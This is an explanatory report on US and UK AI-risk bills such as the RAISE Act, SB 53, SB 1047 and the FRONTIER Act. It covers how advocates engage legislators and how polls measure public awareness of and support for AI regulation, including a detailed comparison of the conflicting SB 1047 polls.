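# Public awareness of AI regulation and how advocates engage lawmakers on AI-risk bills

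## AI-risk bills and the people who try to influence them

An AI-risk bill is a proposed law meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for example by requiring developers to publish safety plans, test their systems, report accidents or not build certain systems. Legislators also write many other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. Sponsors of AI-risk bills worry mainly about mass casualties, very large economic damage and systems that escape human control. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026.

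Campaigners for and against these bills both tell legislators that the public is on their side. Whether that claim sways a vote depends on what people have heard, what they think of it, how much they care, whether they contact anyone, and whether the legislator notices.

### What the bills require

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person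 did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act applies to few firms. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an AI application does not by itself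 make a business subject to the developer rules.

California's SB 53 has the same core but a longer deadline, giving developers 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois largely copied the other two states, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted, and added a yearly audit by an independent party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the earlier laws. Audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

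California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that preceded all three, already included outside audits. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) describes how legislators weakened the bill. The largest change, which the AI company Anthropic requested, let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent.

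Some of the most contested measures would restrict states instead of AI developers through preemption, in which a federal rule blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025, Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. After the Senate removed it, President Trump signed an executive order that December directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

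Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. The bill would require AI developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with more requirements for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules to protect minors, their generally applicable laws and control over their own purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

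In November Trahan published an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A state could then require tougher audits than the federal ones, which it probably could not do under the July text. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as "more protective".

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that conflicting state definitions burden companies, especially small ones. Alan Butler, who heads a privacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should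 keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

Bans are a newer approach. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of AI systems that could seriously damage national security by displacing or disabling human authorities, and would punish offenders with fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed on September 23, 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass.

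| Measure | Place | Core requirement | Status, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Safety protocol, yearly outside audit, ability to shut a model down | Governor vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | Brookings |
| SB 53 | California | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| RAISE Act | New York | Published safety framework, incident reports, registration with the state | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | National Law Review |
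| SB 315 | Illinois | Published safety framework, incident reports, yearly outside audit | Signed July 6, 2026; most duties start January 1, 2027 | Wilson Sonsini |
| Moratorium | US Congress | Ten-year halt to state AI laws | Senate struck it, 99 to 1, on July 1, 2025 | Broadband Breakfast |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte-Trahan) | US Congress | Federal transparency, audit and reporting duties; limits on state laws in those areas | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes | Lau and colleagues |
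| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | UK | Ban on developing superintelligent systems | Introduced September 2026; not law | Pinsent Masons |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse within weeks if it does not pass before this Congress ends, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January, and that Trahan may pursue the bill without her Republican partner.

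### Who decides at each stage

Anyone can draft a bill, but only a legislator can introduce it. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drafted the UK bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought it to Parliament. In American legislatures, the sponsor's staff usually write the text with the legislature's own lawyers, so a staffer has more say over the wording at this stage than at any later one.

Sponsors sometimes circulate a discussion draft to collect reactions before formally introducing a bill (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did so in June 2026 with a draft that would have frozen state limits on AI development for three years. By July they had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal bill addresses. Trahan's office credits the change to feedback from Public Knowledge,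 a group that now backs the bill. The text did change in the direction the group wanted, though a sponsor has reason to describe her rewrite as responsive.

Next the bill goes to a committee. In most American legislatures the chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, so the chair can end a bill by doing nothing. Committee staff choose witnesses with the chair, write the background memo and prepare amendments. A bill can return to committee after being amended. The header of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* shows that senators twice took the bill out of committee, amended it and sent it back.

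The majority leader generally decides whether a bill gets a floor vote. In Utah, a House committee approved Fiefia's AI-risk bill, HB 286, without dissent. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reported that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back.

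One member seldom changes the result once a vote is called. The US Senate is a partial exception because much of its business runs on unanimous consent, so a lone senator can block a shortcut or a late change, although a large enough majority can still pass the bill. In November 2026 two Oregon senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, withheld consent to a time agreement on an energy-permitting bill, and the Senate never took up the amendment package that the agreement would have allowed. The bill still passed, 62 to 33, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

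A governor can sign or veto a bill, and legislators can usually override a veto only with a supermajority. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it.

Governors can also use the threat of a veto to rewrite a bill. After New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with its sponsors, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes. Legislators then repealed the original article and replaced it. Advocates who stop work when a bill passes can miss the negotiations that settle its final terms.

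In Britain, the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and royal assent is a formality. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning a legislator outside the government introduced it. Such bills rarely become law because they lack time and ministers' support.

### Informing, lobbying and the people who do it

A person who explains to a legislator how AI companies test their models, without taking a position on any bill, is informing. If she asks the legislator or an aide for a vote in favor of the FRONTIER Act, that is direct lobbying. If she emails supporters and urges them to call their representatives about the bill, that is grassroots lobbying. Advocates call the specific action they want from a legislator an "ask," and making one can turn an informational meeting into direct lobbying.

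US tax law lets charities educate without limit but restricts their lobbying. Under an optional spending test, a small charity may spend up to 20% of its budget on lobbying, and the largest may spend up to $1 million a year. No more than a quarter of a charity's allowance may go to grassroots lobbying. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organizations to register and report once their paid lobbying of Congress or senior officials passes certain thresholds, but it does not cover grassroots lobbying.

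Four kinds of actor appear again and again in fights over AI-risk bills:

- Campaign groups on AI risk, such as ControlAI, which warns that superintelligent systems could cause human extinction.
- Child-safety, consumer and privacy groups, many of which fear that a federal AI law would wipe out state protections they fought for.
- AI companies and their trade associations, which do not always agree: Schruers's association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, while Anthropic paid for a poll that showed support for a Massachusetts bill.
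- Legislators' staff, who meet the advocates, read the text and advise the member.

### Awareness, support and salience

Suppose a town council plans to empty household bins every two weeks instead of every week. A resident who has heard of the plan is aware of it, even if she doesn't know when it starts. Whether she is for or against it is her position, and pollsters add up these positions to measure support and opposition. Salience is how much the plan will affect her vote in the next council election. If eight in ten residents oppose the plan but base their votes on schools and taxes, the council can ignore their opposition with little political risk. Twenty people who vote only on the bin plan may worry a councillor more.

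Advocates often present one measure of public opinion, such as support for a bill, as though it were another, such as awareness of it. GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, reported that in a poll Anthropic paid for, 75% of Massachusetts voters strongly or somewhat supported a state AI bill. Respondents could have first heard of the bill from the question itself, so the 75% figure measures support but doesn't show how many voters already knew about the bill.

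A second poll comes closer to measuring salience. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group that opposes the federal preemption bill, published surveys of the two sponsors' districts in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). In Obernolte's district, 56% opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favored it. Even the 43% probably overstates the issue's effect on votes, because respondents considered AI on its own, while voters in an election also weigh prices, party and other concerns.

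Polls also have a margin of error, the range within which chance alone could have moved a result. Pollsters usually set it so that, if they drew many random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share *p* of *n* respondents, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters publish that widest margin. The survey of Obernolte's district reached 866 likely voters, which gives a margin of 3.3 percentage points and a range of about 53% to 59% for the 56% result. The survey of Trahan's district reached 637, which gives a margin of 3.9 points. A subgroup of 200 people would have a margin of about 7 points.

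The margin of error is wider for the difference between two polls than for either poll alone, because chance affects both. In Trahan's district, 63% opposed weakening the laws on catastrophic risk, seven points more than in Obernolte's. The margin on that gap is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the two questions did not refer to the same laws. The published margins are exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger if the pollster weighted the answers to match the electorate, as pollsters commonly do. No margin of error accounts for a slanted question or for the people who declined to answer.

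## What people know about the laws that govern AI

A pollster could truthfully describe people with very different levels of knowledge as "aware". One person may have read a good deal about AI without knowing that any law applies to it. Another may know that California has passed some law on AI safety, but not what it requires. A third may know that SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident. An advocate who tells a legislator that voters back a bill by name is implying that many voters know this kind of detail, but the surveys suggest that most have read about AI without knowing that any law applies to it.

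### Having heard of AI

In two rounds of a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" Of the 1,320 people who answered from June 16 to July 19, 2026, about 23% had heard a great deal, 20% a lot, 34% a moderate amount, 19% a little and 5% nothing at all. After rounding, 76% had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 78% of the 1,330 people who answered from February 17 to March 20.

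The two-point drop is well inside the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for each round. The formula for a simple random sample in the previous section gives only 2.7 points for 1,320 people, but weighting makes the margin larger. Annenberg estimates that its weights increase the variance of the results by a factor of 1.67, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.67, or about 1.3.

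Young people and frequent users had heard the most. In the summer round, 89% of people under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 69% of those aged 65 or over. The figure was 53% among people who had not used AI in the past month.

"A moderate amount" means different things to different people, and even to the same person in different months. Annenberg asked 1,240 people this question in both rounds, and their two answers had a correlation of only 0.56, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second exactly and 0 that it was no help. Some people will have heard more about AI between March and June. But nobody can have heard less, and the overall share did not rise, so much of the change in answers probably came from people describing the same experience in different words.

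People who have heard of AI may also have different uses of it in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents about particular uses. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard that AI could help assess claims for welfare benefits. National Technology's *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI* adds that 61% had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Someone who thinks of driverless cars when a pollster mentions "AI regulation" has a different law in mind from those in the previous section.

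### Knowing that a rule exists

Far fewer people know of any law on AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They ran the study at the University of Melbourne, which funded it together with the accounting firm KPMG. They recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country from commercial survey panels and checked the samples against national statistics on age, gender and region.

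Of these people, 83% did not know of "any laws, regulation or policy that apply to AI in their country". The remaining 17% met a low standard for awareness, since a government policy counted as well as a law and respondents did not have to name or describe the rule.

Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Awareness was at least 27% in India, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Costa Rica and Nigeria. Among advanced economies, it was highest in Norway at 32%, followed by Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland at 24% each. It was below 17% in every other advanced economy.

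In the United States, 11% of people knew of a law that governs AI, while 72% thought AI regulation was necessary, according to KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The report gives no separate awareness figure for the United Kingdom, only an upper limit of 17% that covers most advanced economies. Of the 1,029 British respondents, 80% wanted regulation (KPMG, 2025). In both countries, far more people want AI rules than know of one.

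The 17% is an average of countries, not an estimate for the world's population. Each country supplied about a thousand people, so Estonia counts roughly as much as India. The samples from emerging economies also included too many university graduates, who made up 87% of respondents in India. The differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, which supports the ranking of the countries. The percentages for India and China may still be too high for their general populations.

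People who had AI training, or who felt that they understood AI and could use it well, were more likely to say they knew of a rule. The correlations ran from 0.34 to 0.42, which means that each measure shared only 12% to 18% of its variation with awareness of a rule. The researchers suggest that AI literacy programs could make more people aware of regulation. They might, but curiosity about AI could also lead a person both to take a course and to read about AI laws. All of these measures are self-reported, so people who tend to claim knowledge would score higher on both training or skill and awareness, which would inflate the correlations.

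The American figure is nearly two years old. The fieldwork ended after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but before California, New York and Illinois enacted their AI-risk laws. More Americans may know of a rule now that more rules exist, but Annenberg did not ask about this in 2026.

### Judging rules that one has not heard of

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether existing regulation and safeguards were good enough, and 43% of respondents said yes. Only 17% knew of a rule on AI. Even if all of those people said yes, the remaining 26% of respondents who said yes knew of no rule, so they make up at least 60% of those who approved.

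This is the minimum. If everyone who knew of a rule were dissatisfied, all 43 percent would have approved of rules they could not identify. In general, when *S* percent are satisfied and *A* percent are aware, at least *S* − *A* percent are satisfied without being aware.

The same subtraction works for single countries. *The Australian Story* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Australians who knew of no AI rule at 90%, and KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) gives the figure for New Zealand.

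| Place | Knew of an AI rule | Called safeguards sufficient | Satisfied but knew of no rule, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 countries | 17% | 43% | 26 points | Gillespie and colleagues |
| China | 49% | 69% | 20 points | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Norway | 32% | 51% | 19 points | Gillespie and colleagues |
| United States | 11% | 29% | 18 points | KPMG |
| Australia | 10% | 30% | 20 points | Gillespie and colleagues |
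| New Zealand | 6% | 23% | 17 points | KPMG |
| Czech Republic | 5% | 36% | 31 points | Gillespie and colleagues |

This problem also affects the polling that supporters of regulation cite. Across the 47 countries, 38% of respondents called the safeguards insufficient, and at least 21 of those 38 points came from people who knew of no rule. In the United States, 54% were dissatisfied, and at least 43 of those points came from people who knew of none. An advocate who tells a legislator that "most Americans think our AI laws are too weak" is therefore mostly citing people who knew of no AI law.

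The 43% combines answers to four statements. Two were that there is adequate regulation and that current law helps make the use of AI safe. The other two were about governance processes and about safeguards that make the respondent feel comfortable. Each respondent answered about one of four randomly assigned subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring and promotion. Someone asked about healthcare might reasonably think that hospitals check their equipment carefully, whether or not they have heard of a law requiring it, so their answer wouldn't be a judgment on AI legislation.

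Answers to these statements seem to reflect general trust in AI more than an assessment of the law. People who thought the rules were adequate also tended to trust AI systems more, with a correlation of 0.67, which is high for survey research. Gillespie and colleagues take this as a reason to build good regulation. But the influence could as easily run the other way, with people who already trust AI assuming that somebody has taken care of the rules.

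Opinions about AI regulation deserve some weight even when the people who hold them do not know the law. A diner who has had food poisoning twice in a year can fairly conclude that restaurant inspection is failing, though she has never read the hygiene code. In the same way, a person who keeps receiving AI-generated scam calls has some evidence that the current rules do not protect him. But he cannot tell a legislator whether the rules are weak, unenforced or nonexistent, and each of those problems needs a different bill.

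A poll on whether AI regulation is adequate should first ask whether people know of any, then report results separately for those who do and those who don't. It should also offer "don't know" as an answer. Otherwise, the result is best read as a measure of how protected people feel.

### Knowing a particular bill

Neither the Melbourne team nor Annenberg asked people about a law by name, but their results put some limits on how many people could have known of one.

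The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case, because it applies to every member state and entered into force on August 1, 2024, three months before the Melbourne fieldwork began. Czechs who knew of the Act and understood that it applied in their country should have answered that they knew of a rule, but only 5% of Czechs did. Gillespie and colleagues also found no difference in awareness between people in countries under the Act and people in other advanced economies. Norway and Switzerland, both outside the EU, were among the countries with the highest awareness.

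The researchers attribute this to the Act's first obligations beginning on February 2, 2025, just after they finished their research. That is plausible, and more Europeans may have heard of the Act since. But by then the EU had negotiated the law for more than three years and published the final text without producing a visible difference in what the public knew.

The closest evidence for Americans comes from the spring 2026 survey round in which Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Of the 1,330 respondents, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. Annenberg also asked them whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Only 1% were unsure, and 65% answered "too little".

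Some of that gap may come from how the survey handled unsure answers. Annenberg's published results combine "don't know", "not sure" and refusals, and do not show which questions listed "not sure" as a choice. People choose that answer much more often when it is listed. But 42% of people who did not use AI were unsure, against 28% of heavy users. The survey format probably does not explain this difference, since most respondents answered online and only a small number by phone, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). The difference between users and non-users suggests that at least some of the uncertainty comes from people who have had little reason to think about the question.

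Members of Congress have been fighting over this division of power, first with the moratorium and then with the FRONTIER Act. A third of the public had no view on the simplest version of the question, so few people probably had a settled view on preemption. The 52% did not endorse preemption, because a person can want Washington to take the lead and also want California to keep its own stricter rules, which is roughly what Trahan proposed in November.

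Company names offer a rough comparison for how widely people recognize names in AI news. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's online panel between March 13 and 20, 2026, and asked which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of the five companies the researchers call Big Tech (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta), while 74% had heard of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI.

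More than half of voters did not recognize Anthropic, even though it had been in the headlines that spring over a dispute with the Defense Department. The RAISE Act, a state law that has had much less coverage, is probably no better known. Recognition of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less, and 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. If knowledge of bills follows the same pattern, the people who can discuss one with their legislator will be more educated and more Democratic than the district as a whole.

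### Why people's own reports mislead

People overstate what they know, sometimes out of embarrassment and sometimes because the question suggests an answer. For example, someone asked whether any law applies to AI may say yes because they assume one must. To detect overstatement, Alvarez and colleagues included an invented company, Moros, on their list. Only 1.8% of voters claimed to have heard of it, which suggests that few overstated their awareness of real companies such as Google.

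The same error would matter much more for a little-known bill. Suppose 5% of voters tick the name of a state AI law, and about 2% would tick any name on the list. Then two in five of those who claimed to know the law may not have heard of it. False answers also varied by age, with voters aged 18 to 30 about three points more likely than those 65 or over to say they knew Moros. A poll measuring awareness of an AI-risk bill therefore needs to include at least one invented bill, with a name as dull and plausible as the real ones.

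People also understate what they know. A human resources manager may apply discrimination law every week when she uses hiring software, but answer that she knows of no law on AI because she thinks of discrimination law as employment law. Many countries rely on privacy, consumer and other existing laws to govern AI, as Gillespie and colleagues note. In such a country, "no" can also be a fairly accurate answer from someone who knows that the legislature has not passed an AI law. The 83% figure does not distinguish these people from those who have never thought about the matter.

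The Melbourne survey included a small factual test of respondents' self-reports, with questions on whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. About 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% did not know that it relied on AI.

The team had asked the same questions in 17 of the countries in 2022. In Brazil, the share of people who reported knowing about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 63% in 2024, but the share who failed to recognize AI in these everyday technologies barely changed, from 26% to 27%. In Estonia, self-reported knowledge rose from 26% to 50%, while the share who failed to recognize AI went from 34% to 36%. The test had only three items, and someone may have learned a great deal about chatbots without learning how social media works. Still, the results suggest that a rise in reported awareness may not mean a rise in knowledge.

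To test what people know about a specific law, such as the RAISE Act, a pollster could ask which government enacted it, whether it applies to a shop that only buys a chatbot, and how soon a developer must report a critical safety incident. The answers would show who knows what the law does and who knows only its name. They would also reveal people who support the law because they think it does something else, such as ban deepfakes.

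Guessing inflates quiz scores, but a pollster can correct for it. If a question has *k* possible answers, a share *c* of people get it right, and everyone who doesn't know guesses at random, then the share who know is (*c* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). When 40% choose correctly among four answers, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. The correction is rough, because people who know a little can rule out some wrong answers and do better than chance. People who take a survey online can also look the answers up.

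The hardest part of testing what people know about AI laws is choosing which facts matter. A voter who has forgotten the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline but knows that it requires the largest AI companies to publish safety plans understands the bill well enough to have an opinion on it. She would still fail a quiz on deadlines and penalties. A fairer quiz would cover the few points on which the bill's supporters and opponents disagree.

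## How polls measure support for an AI bill

Few people have heard of any particular AI bill, so pollsters have to describe a bill before asking whether people support it. Respondents are then supporting or opposing the pollster's description. In August 2024, two pollsters surveyed Californians about SB 1047 less than a week apart. One reported that 65% of voters supported the bill, and the other reported 28%.

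A pollster can get either kind of result without inventing a single answer. She makes five decisions, and each can move the numbers:

1. She chooses whom to ask. She might survey all adults, registered voters, or only "likely voters", the people she expects to turn out.
2. She describes the bill. A description short enough to read leaves most of the bill out, and she can call the same office a safety board or a bureaucracy.
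3. She gives arguments from both sides, from one side, or from neither.
4. She chooses the possible answers. If she leaves out "not sure", undecided people have to pick a side.
5. She or her sponsor, the organization that pays for the poll, chooses which result to publicize. Pollsters call the overall percentages the "topline".

### Five polls on SB 1047

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for rules against catastrophic AI risk, surveyed 1,000 Californians online about SB 1047 on July 9, 2024. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the full questionnaire. AIPI told respondents that the bill would require developers to conduct safety tests and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then told them that supporters worried people would use powerful AI for cyberattacks and biological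 weapons. It described opponents as thinking that the supporters were "fear mongering" and that the law would "needlessly create red tape", push companies out of California and hit small developers hardest. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

AIPI included the opponents' view, but perhaps did not give it an equal chance. Few people object to punishing a company that took no precautions, and someone who accuses others of fearmongering can sound less reasonable than someone worried about biological weapons.

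A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, whose partner Adam Rosenblatt published the wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The firm told 1,005 likely voters that the bill would create "a new California state regulatory agency" and that small startups might owe "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people expected such rules to drive companies and jobs out of the state, and it gave no argument in the bill's favor. In the poll, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it, and 26% were neutral.

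Just before this question, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. It then asked them how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They therefore read about SB 1047 with those jobs in mind.

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote that the poll "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring", according to The American Prospect. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. The question was accurate about the fines but not about who would pay them, because the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold excluded nearly any company that voters would picture as a small startup.

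Wiener also called the question a "push poll". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a survey, meant to spread a message to as many voters as possible, and the callers often don't record the answers. Bold Decision interviewed about as many people as an ordinary pollster would and published the results, so it is fairer to say that it asked a leading question.

In September AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, this came after critics had attacked earlier polls that showed wide support. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post that favors the bill, instead describes the joint poll as the supporters' reply to the Chamber.

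AIPI and Ball's joint question runs to about 140 words. They described the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. They wrote that opponents feared "centralization of power within the AI industry", because the bill might harm open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely California voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

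In the same week, the survey firm YouGov asked 1,136 registered voters about the bill. The results are in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). An omnibus is a survey in which several clients buy questions. YouGov told respondents that the bill would require developers to test the most powerful new systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid. It did not give them any argument against the bill. Of those surveyed, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure.

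YouGov also told respondents that the attorney general could hold a company accountable for failing to test or to adopt safeguards, but by then legislators had limited such lawsuits to cases of actual or imminent harm. The supporters' description overstated the scope of enforcement, much as the Chamber's description overstated the bill's reach.

The table adds an early August poll described in AIPI's *Poll*. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or neutral and gives supporters as a share of the rest.

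| Sponsor and dates (2024) | Sample | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% | Future of Life Institute |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% | AIPI |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% | Rosenblatt |
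| Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | 1,136 US registered voters | 78% | 12% | 10% | 87% | Economic Security Project Action |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% | AIPI |

### Explaining the 34-point gap

Support was 34 points higher in the joint poll than in the Chamber poll. To estimate how large a gap chance could produce between two separate polls, square each poll's margin of error, add the squares and take the square root. The Chamber poll had a margin of 3.09 points and the joint poll 3.5, so the margin on the difference is √(3.09² + 3.5²), or about 4.7 points, which is about a seventh of the actual gap.

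The true margin is probably a little wider. The Chamber's 3.09 points is exactly the margin for a simple random sample of 1,005 people, so it does not account for weighting. AIPI's published margin for July was 5.2 points, the same as for a simple random sample of only about 355 people. Even if both polls had margins that wide, chance would account for only about seven points of the gap.

The five weeks between the polls cannot explain much of the difference either. During that time legislators amended and passed the bill, and Elon Musk endorsed it, so some voters may have changed their minds. Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, and The American Prospect reported 70% in a later AIPI poll that month. If that rise was real, opinion moved 11 points in about seven weeks. But AIPI's early-August poll ended four days before the Chamber's began and measured support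 37 points higher.

Both pollsters also surveyed likely California voters online, but their answer options differed. Bold Decision offered "neutral" on this question but not "not sure". Leaving out the people who chose neither side narrows the gap only from 34 points to 33.

That leaves the description of the bill, the missing argument in its favor and the earlier question about jobs. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because Bold Decision changed all three at once. A pollster could have separated their effects by randomly giving respondents different versions of the question.

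AIPI's results changed little when Ball helped with the polling. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% in the joint poll. This is some evidence that AIPI's earlier questions were not badly slanted. But support might have been lower if the joint question had included the opponents' best argument. It presented their worry about open-source AI, which means little to most voters, and left out the Chamber's claim that companies would take jobs out of California.

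The 16-point gap between the YouGov poll and the joint poll is harder to explain. YouGov gave no opposing arguments, which probably raised support. It also surveyed voters nationwide, and those outside California have less reason to worry about the state losing jobs. Either difference could have had the larger effect.

### Choosing which number to publicize

A single poll can produce several different figures for support. In July AIPI asked the same 1,000 people several questions about SB 1047. It found that 59% supported the bill, 57% agreed more with its supporters' arguments and 52% thought the governor should sign it, but only 47% thought their own legislators should vote for it. Opposition also fell, from 20% to 15%, while the share who were not sure rose from 22% to 38%. Apparently, many people who liked the description of the bill hesitated to tell a legislator how to vote on it.

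AIPI publicized the 59%, which its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* presents as an "overwhelming majority". A legislator would have learned more about how her constituents wanted her to vote from the 47%, or from the 38% who had no view.

Support for individual provisions also varied. In July, 74% of respondents supported requiring safety measures for advanced models and 73% supported an emergency shutdown capability, but only 53% supported a new Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance. An advocate can present support for the most popular provision as support for the bill.

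Support for the bill in the joint poll fell as respondents read more. On the first question, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. AIPI and Ball then gave fuller arguments from each side, and 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. Next they listed well-known people and groups on each side, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the bill and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi against it. After reading the list, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents. AIPI's headline, that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, comes from the first question. The last question gives a ratio of about 1.5.

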